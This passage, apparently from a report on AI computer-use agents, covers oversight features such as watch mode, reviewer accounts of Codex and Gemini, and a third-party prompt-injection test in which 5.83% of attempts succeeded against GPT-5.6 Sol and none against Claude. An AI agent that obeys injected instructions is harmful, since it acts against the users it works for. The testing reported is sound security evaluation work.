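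Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether automatic checks stop prompt injection, which watch mode was partly meant to address. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic review. The tests used Trajectory Labs' browser connection, so they didn't cover the safeguards in Anthropic's or OpenAI's browser products. OpenAI has since updated its review system.

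The help pages from OpenAI and Google give no figures on how many users open a live view, take over a task or notice a mistake.

### What reviewers have found

Independent tests support some of the companies' descriptions. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* reports that Codex worked in several Mac apps at once, using its own cursors, without bringing the apps to the front. Siddiqui describes Gemini on a phone stopping just before checkout, and Singh saw it do the same when he used it to order groceries. These are individual accounts, and none of the reviewers tried to measure how many mistakes a user would miss.

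Gemini's background work on the phone has also interrupted users more than Google suggests, because the panel for talking to it blocked the screen until September. Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026) found an unreleased feature that would minimise the panel automatically (*Gemini could finally let you use your phone while it thinks*).
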